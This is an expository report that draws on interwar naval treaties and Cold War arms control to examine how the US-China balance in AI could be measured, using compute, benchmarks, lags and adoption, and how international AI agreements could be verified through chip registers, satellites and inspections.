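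American building plans made this harder. Congress had refused to fund the full number of ships the treaty allowed, and Munson puts the ratio that Britain, the United States and Japan built between the wars at about 5:4:3. Japan therefore had about three-quarters of American strength, more than it had asked for in 1921. Franklin Roosevelt then persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships, which would bring the American fleet up to the treaty's limits and reduce Japan's strength towards 60 percent of America's.

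In Japan, the ratio had become a question of honour. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) traces growing opposition among naval officers, particularly on the naval general staff. Another Admiral Katō, Katō Kanji, led the opposition. When Japan accepted 60 percent, he had sworn that war with America began that day. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the 1930 treaty approved, and was shot soon afterwards. By the mid-1930s Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and no politician dared to confront the admirals. Governments, which had wanted to save money in the 1920s, had also come to see building warships as a way out of the Depression.

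Poor monitoring explains almost none of the breakdown of the interwar naval treaties. The powers scrapped their battleships as agreed, each knew roughly how many the others had, and Japan left openly. Inspectors might have caught the cruisers that exceeded the tonnage limit, but Admiral Katō Kanji would still have objected to the 60 percent ratio for Japan.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

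In the early Cold War, the United States had trouble even counting Soviet bombers. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once. American intelligence estimated the following year that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960. It ended up with fewer than 200, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s alone. Analysts had estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build that many. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers of its own, had little reason to question the estimate.

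U-2 spy planes began to correct the error in 1956 by photographing Soviet airfields, which held few of the new bombers. But the planes could cover only part of the Soviet Union, which shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the previous U-2 flights combined.

In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after studying more satellite photographs, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. That was still several times the real number, but it was accurate enough to show which side was ahead.

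### What made missiles countable

Satellites also made it possible to limit weapons without letting inspectors in. In 1972 the two governments concluded the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement. The ABM Treaty allowed each side only two missile-defense sites, with 100 interceptors at each, so that neither could block the other's retaliation. A later protocol cut this to one site each. The interim agreement froze launchers for five years at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

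Under both agreements, each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide weapons from them. The agreements thus protected an activity that each side had treated as espionage.

The negotiators counted launchers because these were far harder to hide than spare missiles or warheads. A missile silo, an underground launch shaft, takes many months to build, stays in one place and shows up clearly from space. Submarines came out of a few known yards. Satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. The interim agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides fitted more of them to each missile. Within a decade each had added thousands, much as the navies of the 1920s had put their money into cruisers.

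Later treaties counted warheads by agreed rules and inspection. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a given missile carried. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the covered warheads on it. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, because the two sides found that rule convenient.

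Satellites could also detect violations, but detection alone did not settle the dispute. In 1983 they revealed a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989.

American senators objected that the interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union over a third more launchers than the United States. The overall balance was much better for the United States than that figure suggested, because it had about twice as many warheads and three times as many long-range bombers. Congress still asked for equal numbers in future treaties, and in 1974 the two governments agreed to aim for a combined 2,400 launchers and bombers each. Equality was an obvious ratio for two powers to agree on, but with a third nuclear power it is much harder to find an obvious ratio.

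### Three nuclear powers

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after inspections stopped.

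Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not accept. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin dismissed an informal extension. A White House spokesperson quoted in the Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends* knew of no agreement to keep the limits. In December 2026, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* found that no negotiations were under way in any format.

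American officials criticize New START for leaving out China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'* reports that an American under secretary of state said in February 2026 that China was on track for more than 1,000 by 2030. That is consistent with a Stockholm research institute's estimate that the arsenal has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. These totals include stored warheads, so they can't be compared with New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The equivalent American total was 3,748 in September 2023, and Russia's is probably more than 4,000.

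China's ambassador replied that its arsenal was "not in the same league" and that asking it to join three-way talks was not "fair, reasonable or realistic", according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. The possible ratios show why China resists. A freeze at today's numbers would hold it to about a sixth of the American total. An equal ceiling would require the United States and Russia to scrap more than four-fifths of their warheads, or let China expand its arsenal to about six times its current size.

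There are faint signs that a compromise between these positions may be possible. Trump says that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 American warheads. That cut would leave the United States with nearly three times China's present total. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that when the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. But Russia wants Britain and France in any talks, and Britain has shown no interest in joining.

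Some Americans want the United States to match Russia and China at once. A bipartisan congressional commission concluded in 2023 that the country needed a larger nuclear force, a different one or both, because the two might act together. The argument is strongest if American missiles must be able to destroy enemy missiles on the ground. China has built about 300 new silos. Aiming two warheads at each, whether or not it held a missile, would take 600 warheads, nearly two-fifths of the 1,550 that New START allowed.

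But three powers cannot each match the other two combined, so Russia would have a reason to answer any American increase. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its rivals combined to deter them. He was probably right if the aim is only to be able to retaliate.

### Which conditions AI meets

The agreements that held for a while all covered units that could be counted, applied when change was slow, involved few parties and set a ratio that each party could accept.

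| Condition | Battleships from 1922 | American and Soviet missiles from 1972 | Three nuclear arsenals in 2026 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable units | Yes | Launchers yes, warheads only with special rules and inspections | Silos yes, Chinese warheads only by estimate | Chips partly, the abilities of models poorly |
| Slow change | Yes, years to build a ship | Mostly | Less so, since states can load stored warheads onto missiles | No |
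| Few parties | Five, three of which mattered most | Two | Three, and perhaps five | Two leading states, but many companies |
| Acceptable ratio | Until the 1930s | Rough equality | None yet | None yet |

AI comes closest on the number of parties, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power between them.

It only partly meets the condition of countable units. Chips are physical objects, and large data centres are hard to hide, but better software can get more out of the same chips. Two states could keep exactly to a ratio of chips while the balance between them changed. The Washington negotiators guarded against this by limiting the size of ships and guns as well as total tonnage. Negotiators on AI would have to find some way to limit how good the software could become. (See *Measuring the balance of power in AI*.)

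The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty planned to meet after eight years to consider whether new technology required changes to it. AI changes much faster, with companies releasing new models several times a year, so governments would have to revisit any ratio constantly. Each revision would give them a chance to demand a larger share.

An acceptable ratio may be even harder to find. Freezing the shares in Segal's figures for May 2025 would give China one unit of computing power for every five in the United States. Japan tolerated a ratio of three to five for little more than a decade, and agreed to it only because the freeze on bases made it safer in its own waters. Distance does little to weaken an AI system, unlike a fleet, so negotiators could not offer China the same kind of compensation. The United States would have to offer something else, such as believable limits on what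 it would do with its lead.

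## Measuring the balance of power in AI

The Washington Naval Treaty could fix a ratio because the five navies agreed on what a ton was. AI has no equivalent unit. Analysts compare chips, researchers, users or test scores, and they get very different answers. In late 2026, the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind the best American one by one measure, while by another the United States had 16 times China's computing power. Both figures could be accurate because they measure different things.

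### Comparing rivals in a contest

The American defence department set up an Office of Net Assessment in 1973, and the strategist Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. *Net assessment* means comparing rivals in a particular contest, taking into account their geography, training, supplies and likely responses. The Soviet side had more tanks in Cold War Europe, but a net assessment would also cover how many tanks would start, how fast reinforcements could arrive and how well NATO could stop Soviet tanks without using its own.

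Under the same approach, the danger from a rival's AI depends on how fast defenders work as well as how far the rival lags. Suppose that an American model learns to find a new class of software flaw, and a rival's model can do the same four months later. If American hospitals and power companies fix such flaws within three months, they finish before the rival can find them. If they take seven months, they are exposed for three.

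### Chips and electricity

Compute is the easiest part to measure. Analysts estimate the number of chips from chip makers' sales, company announcements and observations of data centres, then multiply it by each chip's performance. In Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States had five times China's share of AI cluster performance. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from late 2026, puts the ratio at roughly 16 to 1. American companies added a great deal of compute between the two estimates, but the estimates may also count different chips.

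Counting AI chips by location can mislead because companies in one country may use chips in another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia have long rented capacity to Chinese companies. Those chips add to China's capability, but a count of chips in China leaves them out. An American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi poses the same problem for measuring the Gulf states' capability.

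Even the performance gap between two chips cannot be expressed as a single ratio. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. Nvidia's chip is 25 times as fast on the headline figures for running models, but it has only twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Its advantage in practice depends on whether processing speed, memory capacity or memory bandwidth limits the task.

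Compute is also only a rough guide to how good a country's models are. If the computing power behind the best models quadrupled every year, we might expect a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute to trail by two years. On most tests, Chinese models are about half a year behind. Chinese engineers may be getting more out of each chip, and they can learn from American research and models. China's shortage of compute matters more for how many copies of a model it can run than for how good the model is. If two countries had equally good models that ran equally efficiently, the one with 16 times the compute could run 16 times as many copies.

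China has the advantage in electricity supply, generating about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. But the International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres used about 45 percent of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide that year, compared with 25 percent for China and 15 percent for Europe. China therefore seems to have more room to expand its data centres. Neither figure isolates AI, since data centres also run websites and payroll systems, and a large national supply does not guarantee that a grid can deliver a gigawatt to a particular site next year.

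### Researchers and companies

To count top researchers, analysts usually take the people who published at a leading AI conference and look up where they studied and where they work. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. According to 80,000 Hours, more and more of those who took their first degrees in China stay there. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in San Francisco counts towards China's strength in a ranking by place of study and America's in a ranking by place of work. The method also misses people whose employers do not let them publish, some of whom may be the most important.

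Another approach is to count strong companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also saw growing depth in China's AI sector when testing a model from the Beijing company Moonshot in November 2025. A country with many good developers can lose one with little harm to its position. But it also spreads scarce chips among more of them, and its government has more companies to supervise if it ever agrees to limits.

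Counts of models have a similar weakness. Segal reports 40 notable models for the United States in 2024, 15 for China and 3 for Europe. Someone has to decide which models are notable, and the count gives a modest success the same weight as the best model in the world.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Most comparisons of models use *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that developers or outsiders give to each model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, Epoch AI finds that American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

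CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. Its statistical method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI scores AI models on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model had about 12 times the odds. This gap makes a large difference to success rates on hard tasks but very little on easy ones. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, and almost 99.8 percent of those that DeepSeek's model would solve 97 percent of the time.

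Researchers call a test *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. Such a test can hide differences in ability between them. On three sets of mathematics competition problems, DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

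The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own selection implied a lag of only two months. A company has an interest in choosing tests on which its model does well, but CAISI is not neutral either. NIST, its parent agency, describes its role partly as helping to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were private, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers to those. Both facts make its estimate more credible, though it would be better still if a body outside both countries repeated it.

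Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, produced a similar split. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found a much wider gap in hacking. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Asked to exploit 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The two institutes call these results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability only on the 41 browser tasks.

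### Open models and Chinese models

Many of the shortest estimates concern *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so people often treat the lag of open models as China's lag. The two can differ, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and several American companies release open ones. The open lag would shrink if an American company released the best open model and grow if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, but neither would change how far behind China is.

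Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking. It tested two open Chinese models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched American models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on simulated multi-step attacks it only matched an American model from almost seven months earlier. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and it did not test unreleased or closed Chinese models.

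The lag of open models may be more informative about third countries. A government in India or the Gulf can download and run a Chinese model even if it could not make one itself, provided it has enough chips. Moonshot's largest open model needs a cluster of them. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the best open model small enough for a single server scored 10 points below the leader on a widely used index.

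The newest comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether the gap between US and Chinese AI models is closing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the gap had fallen to a record low of 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of AI tests. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

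| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open and closed models, many tests | From January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Two open Chinese models and the closed frontier, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
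| Best Chinese and American models on LiveBench | October 2026 | 3 percent | The Business Times |
| Best Chinese and American models on Artificial Analysis | Late November 2026 | 47 points against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI appear to disagree partly because they use different units. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. It also quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months. A lead of several months can amount to only a few percent on a test where both sides score near the maximum.

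### What a lag in months means

Converting a lag in months into a gap in ability requires an assumption about how fast AI improves. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, or 14 by Epoch's more recent estimate. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals a gap of 15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every T months, a leader who is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader can handle tasks twice as long. The table shows a leader and a laggard who keep to that pattern, starting from illustrative task lengths of eight and four hours.

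| | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2 | 4 hours | 4 months |
| After one year | 64 hours | 32 hours | 2 | 32 hours | 4 months |
| After two years | 512 hours | 256 hours | 2 | 256 hours | 4 months |

The lag and the ratio stay the same while the difference grows 64-fold. If progress also speeds up, the ratio grows too.

Something like this has already happened on Epoch's index. Epoch AI finds that the best score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, which implies a rate of about 8 points a year before then. A seven-month lag meant a gap of less than 5 points at the old rate and means almost 9 at the new one, but a chart of China's lag in months would not have shown this change.

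Progress also comes in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on Epoch's index, 6.1 points behind the best American model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag in time stayed at five months, because it is measured from the release of the first American model to score above 151.6 to the release of Kimi K2.6.

The lag in months matters most for an ability that a model either has or lacks, such as gaining full control of a browser, because it shows how long the leader can use that ability alone. The ratio may matter more for work that many copies of a model can share. A government that fears a decisive advantage should care most about what the leader could do within its lead, and the leader can do much more in four months when progress is fast.

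### What the tests miss

Extrapolating from these numbers is risky. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in September 2026. It also estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model fell from three points behind the leader at the start of September to 18 points behind in late November, partly because Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests.

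METR said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its current tasks were too short. If a leader could handle 64-hour tasks and a laggard 32-hour ones, the test might show only that both had passed 16 hours. This limit is a serious problem because the fear of a sudden shift in power mainly concerns models that can do long, difficult projects.

Ordinary statistical error is also large. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159 points, a spread equivalent to almost nine months of progress. Its estimate for an older DeepSeek model rose by nearly two points between two editions of the index, or about six weeks of progress. Errors for different models are probably correlated, so the ranking is more reliable than those figures suggest, but the same is not true of a lag quoted to the nearest month.

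All of these comparisons leave out most models that companies have built but not released. Suppose that the best released Chinese model trails the best released American one by six months. If American companies keep their models for three months before release and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is eight months. The real gap could also be smaller than six months, because a Chinese company could be hiding its best work. Governments know more about their own companies than about their rivals', so each may correct the estimate differently.

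*Distillation* makes the gap harder to interpret. Developers distil a model by training a new one on its answers, which can be much cheaper than discovering the same methods themselves. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this aggressively, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny it. The Decoder says distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That would make sense if American models refuse many requests for attack code, because a model trained on their answers would have fewer useful examples to learn from.

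If China depends heavily on copying, its models could stay close behind American ones but could not take the lead by copying, and they might fall further behind if American companies blocked access. Tom's Hardware estimates that better defences could stretch the lag to nine months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers other reasons for China's pace. Some Chinese companies concentrate on the most valuable uses and leave out features such as image recognition, and American data companies reportedly sell to them. If China keeps up by choosing its targets well, it will be harder to leave behind than if it relies on copying.

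### Price and use

A slightly weaker model that costs much less may get more work done on the same budget. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop and published the results in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Most produced a fully working site. The task cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, but only $4.35 with OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

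China's price advantage depends on which American model is used for comparison. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with an American model from late 2025 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability and found DeepSeek's cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. List prices may differ from what a company spends to run its model, especially during a price war.

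Measures of use also give conflicting results. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send work to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese. But closed models took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenRouter handles only some of the world's AI traffic, and its customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily.

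It is also unclear which country gains when an American company uses a Chinese model. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase do this on servers outside China's control. The Chinese developer gains reputation and perhaps influence over technical standards, but the American company benefits from the work the model does.

### Spread through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, shifts the balance of power mainly by spreading across the economy. A country can invent the technology, or lead the industry around it, and still fall behind one that uses it in thousands of ordinary businesses.

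Ding's main example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals and had excellent scientists, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits America's ability to spread machine tools and standardised production, which depended on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s, while American businesses made broader use of computers. By this account, a country's power in AI depends less on a few brilliant laboratories and more on having many engineers who can adapt a model to a hospital or a factory. Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it, so rankings based on research may overrate its power.

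If he is right, the balance of power will shift more slowly than test scores suggest, and governments will have more time to respond. But his evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and AI could differ from all of them. Companies had to rebuild factories for electric motors, but they can replace one AI model with another in an afternoon. If AI speeds up AI research, or quickly gives the leading country a new weapon, that country could gain a decisive advantage before the technology spreads far.

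Surveys are the usual way to measure adoption. Microsoft estimated that about 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in late 2025, compared with about 28 percent in the United States, which builds the leading models. But Microsoft bases its estimates partly on data from its own products, and it counts a person who uses a chatbot once a month the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. No survey yet measures how much AI has changed the way each country's businesses work, which is the evidence most needed to apply Ding's theory.

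### Use by armed forces

Military adoption is the hardest to measure. Outsiders can count published contracts, as researchers at Georgetown University did for 343 Chinese military purchases from 2020, but the most important programmes are secret. Contracts also don't show how well soldiers use what their armed force has bought. In a war, training and the supply of spare parts could matter more than the quality of the AI model.

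Relations between companies and the state affect how quickly a good model reaches an army. Segal says China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of civilian technology to its armed forces. The Pentagon, by contrast, fell out with Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk while Anthropic's model was already supporting American combat operations in Iran. The episode shows that a government can lose access to a leading model through a dispute with one of its own country's companies.

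Russia shows the risk of inferring military strength from AI test scores. No Russian company is near the frontier of AI models, but years of war in Ukraine have given the Russian army more experience of drone warfare than the Chinese or American army has. Small models that recognise a target from a moving drone need little of the compute measured in national rankings.

### Where countries stand

The figures below come from different years and mix stocks, shares and scores, so nobody should add them up.

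| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cluster performance, May 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | Part of the remaining 10% | Segal |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 | Segal |
| Scores on Epoch's index, 2025 | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 145 (Qwen3-Max) | 135 (Mistral Medium 3) | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, late November 2026 | 65 | 47 | No figure | Tom's Hardware |
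| Data-centre electricity, 2024 | About 45% | About 25% | About 15% | International Energy Agency |

Europe's most prominent model developer, the French company Mistral, was well behind in 2025. Its Medium 3 model, released that May, scored slightly below OpenAI's o1-mini from the previous September.

Britain's position depends on which country is credited with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. Epoch lists Gemini 3 Pro under both countries in one table and only under the United States in another. If an American company owns the model and an American government can restrict it, Britain's share is mostly in skills. Those skills still have some value, as the work of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests.

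Although India had no model near the frontier, it came third, ahead of Britain, in a Stanford ranking of national AI strength for 2024 that combined dozens of indicators. Such rankings depend on how their makers weight research, investment, skills and other factors. The Gulf states have capital, energy and enthusiastic users, but they rely on American chips and foreign models. Russia has no leading model, and public data on it are too thin for any further useful comparison. None of these countries could match either leader in compute soon, but some could matter in a contest that depends more on adoption or battlefield experience.

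### Whether "parity in AI" has one meaning

Parity in AI means different things in different contests, and the evidence for some of them is poor.

| Contest | What is likely to matter most | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | The best available model, and how fast defenders repair flaws | The best American models are well ahead in attack, but nobody has a good comparison of defences |
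| Automating AI research | Compute, unreleased models and skilled researchers | The United States is far ahead in compute, and outsiders cannot see the unreleased models |
| Economic growth over decades | Adoption, price and ordinary engineering skills | Unclear, since price, revenue and adoption give different answers |
| A war over Taiwan | Distance, weapons production, training and battlefield AI | Comparisons of AI models cannot settle it |

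A government could be even with its rivals in one contest and far behind in another. It might also misjudge its position by choosing the wrong measure, as American analysts did in the 1950s when they assumed Soviet factories would build as much as they could.

Anyone who wants to manage the balance of power in AI would have to decide what to measure before setting a target ratio, and that choice would favour one side. If the best American and Chinese models had equal scores, the United States could still run many more copies. If US compute really is 16 times China's, equal compute would require China to expand sixteenfold or the United States to give up almost 94 percent of its own. Washington would prefer a measure on which the two countries are already close, while Beijing would have good reason to ask for the one on which it is furthest behind.

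## Checking what other states are doing in AI

Tests of released models show a government roughly how far its rival lags or leads, but not whether the rival is secretly training something larger or using its chips in ways it has promised not to. To learn that, a government has to watch the chips, the buildings that hold them and the people who run them. It can do some of this with satellites, without anyone's permission. More exact checks need the rival's cooperation, and the most exact would need new equipment on the chips.

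### What has to be checked

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), sets out the most detailed scheme. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because frontier AI needs at least that much computing power and policing smaller projects would intrude on ordinary computing. States would first declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they do with them. A *verifier*, which could be a rival government or an international body, would then have to establish four things.

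- The declared work happened as described.
- That work kept to the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state will build a hidden cluster, and the chance of detection will be 30 percent. Better checks on declared clusters would not raise that chance.

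Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle establish all four things on its own. Three of the layers are intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The other three are sensors, network taps and security features inside the chips.

### What a state can see for itself

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site can be and still be identified this way. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks too large for the building. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's. In the one study the paper relies on, an image-recognition program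 found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, though intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether a missed site matters depends on what states have agreed to limit. Proposed international agreements would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each H100, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

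| Size in H100s | Power | Can satellites find it, if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 290 days | 790 years |

Satellites could therefore help a lot in checking compliance with the highest proposed limit, because a state would need about 80,000 H100s to break it within a year, and a site that size is hard to hide. They would help much less with the lowest limit, which a state could break in a month using a site that satellites would probably miss. Even with the highest limit, satellites could miss violations, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a state tries to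 conceal its data centres, nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records help narrow the search, although a foreign government usually needs the power company's cooperation to see them. Data centres draw almost the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. So a steady load of 10 megawatts is a reason to look more closely at a site, but proves little by itself.

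Sales records cover more chips than photographs do. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings that house just 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips but would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

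Spies and intercepted messages could expose almost any kind of violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But the watched state cannot limit what a spy learns, and the spying state may be unable to convince others of a violation without revealing its sources.

### Registers, inspectors and insiders

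*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A register could record each AI chip's location from manufacture to destruction. Few factories make these chips, so new ones are much easier to track than those already sold. If every new chip went on the register, states would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

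The simplest way to check a register is to send inspectors, who count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. They could also locate a chip by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method needs no visit, but it gives only a rough location. It also requires each chip to sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

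With a register, rivals learn how many chips a state has and where they are. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than the models, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A government that fears an attack on its data centres may still not want to disclose their locations. But an agreed count of chips would be valuable in itself to anyone managing the balance of power, because current estimates of the American lead in compute differ by a factor of three.

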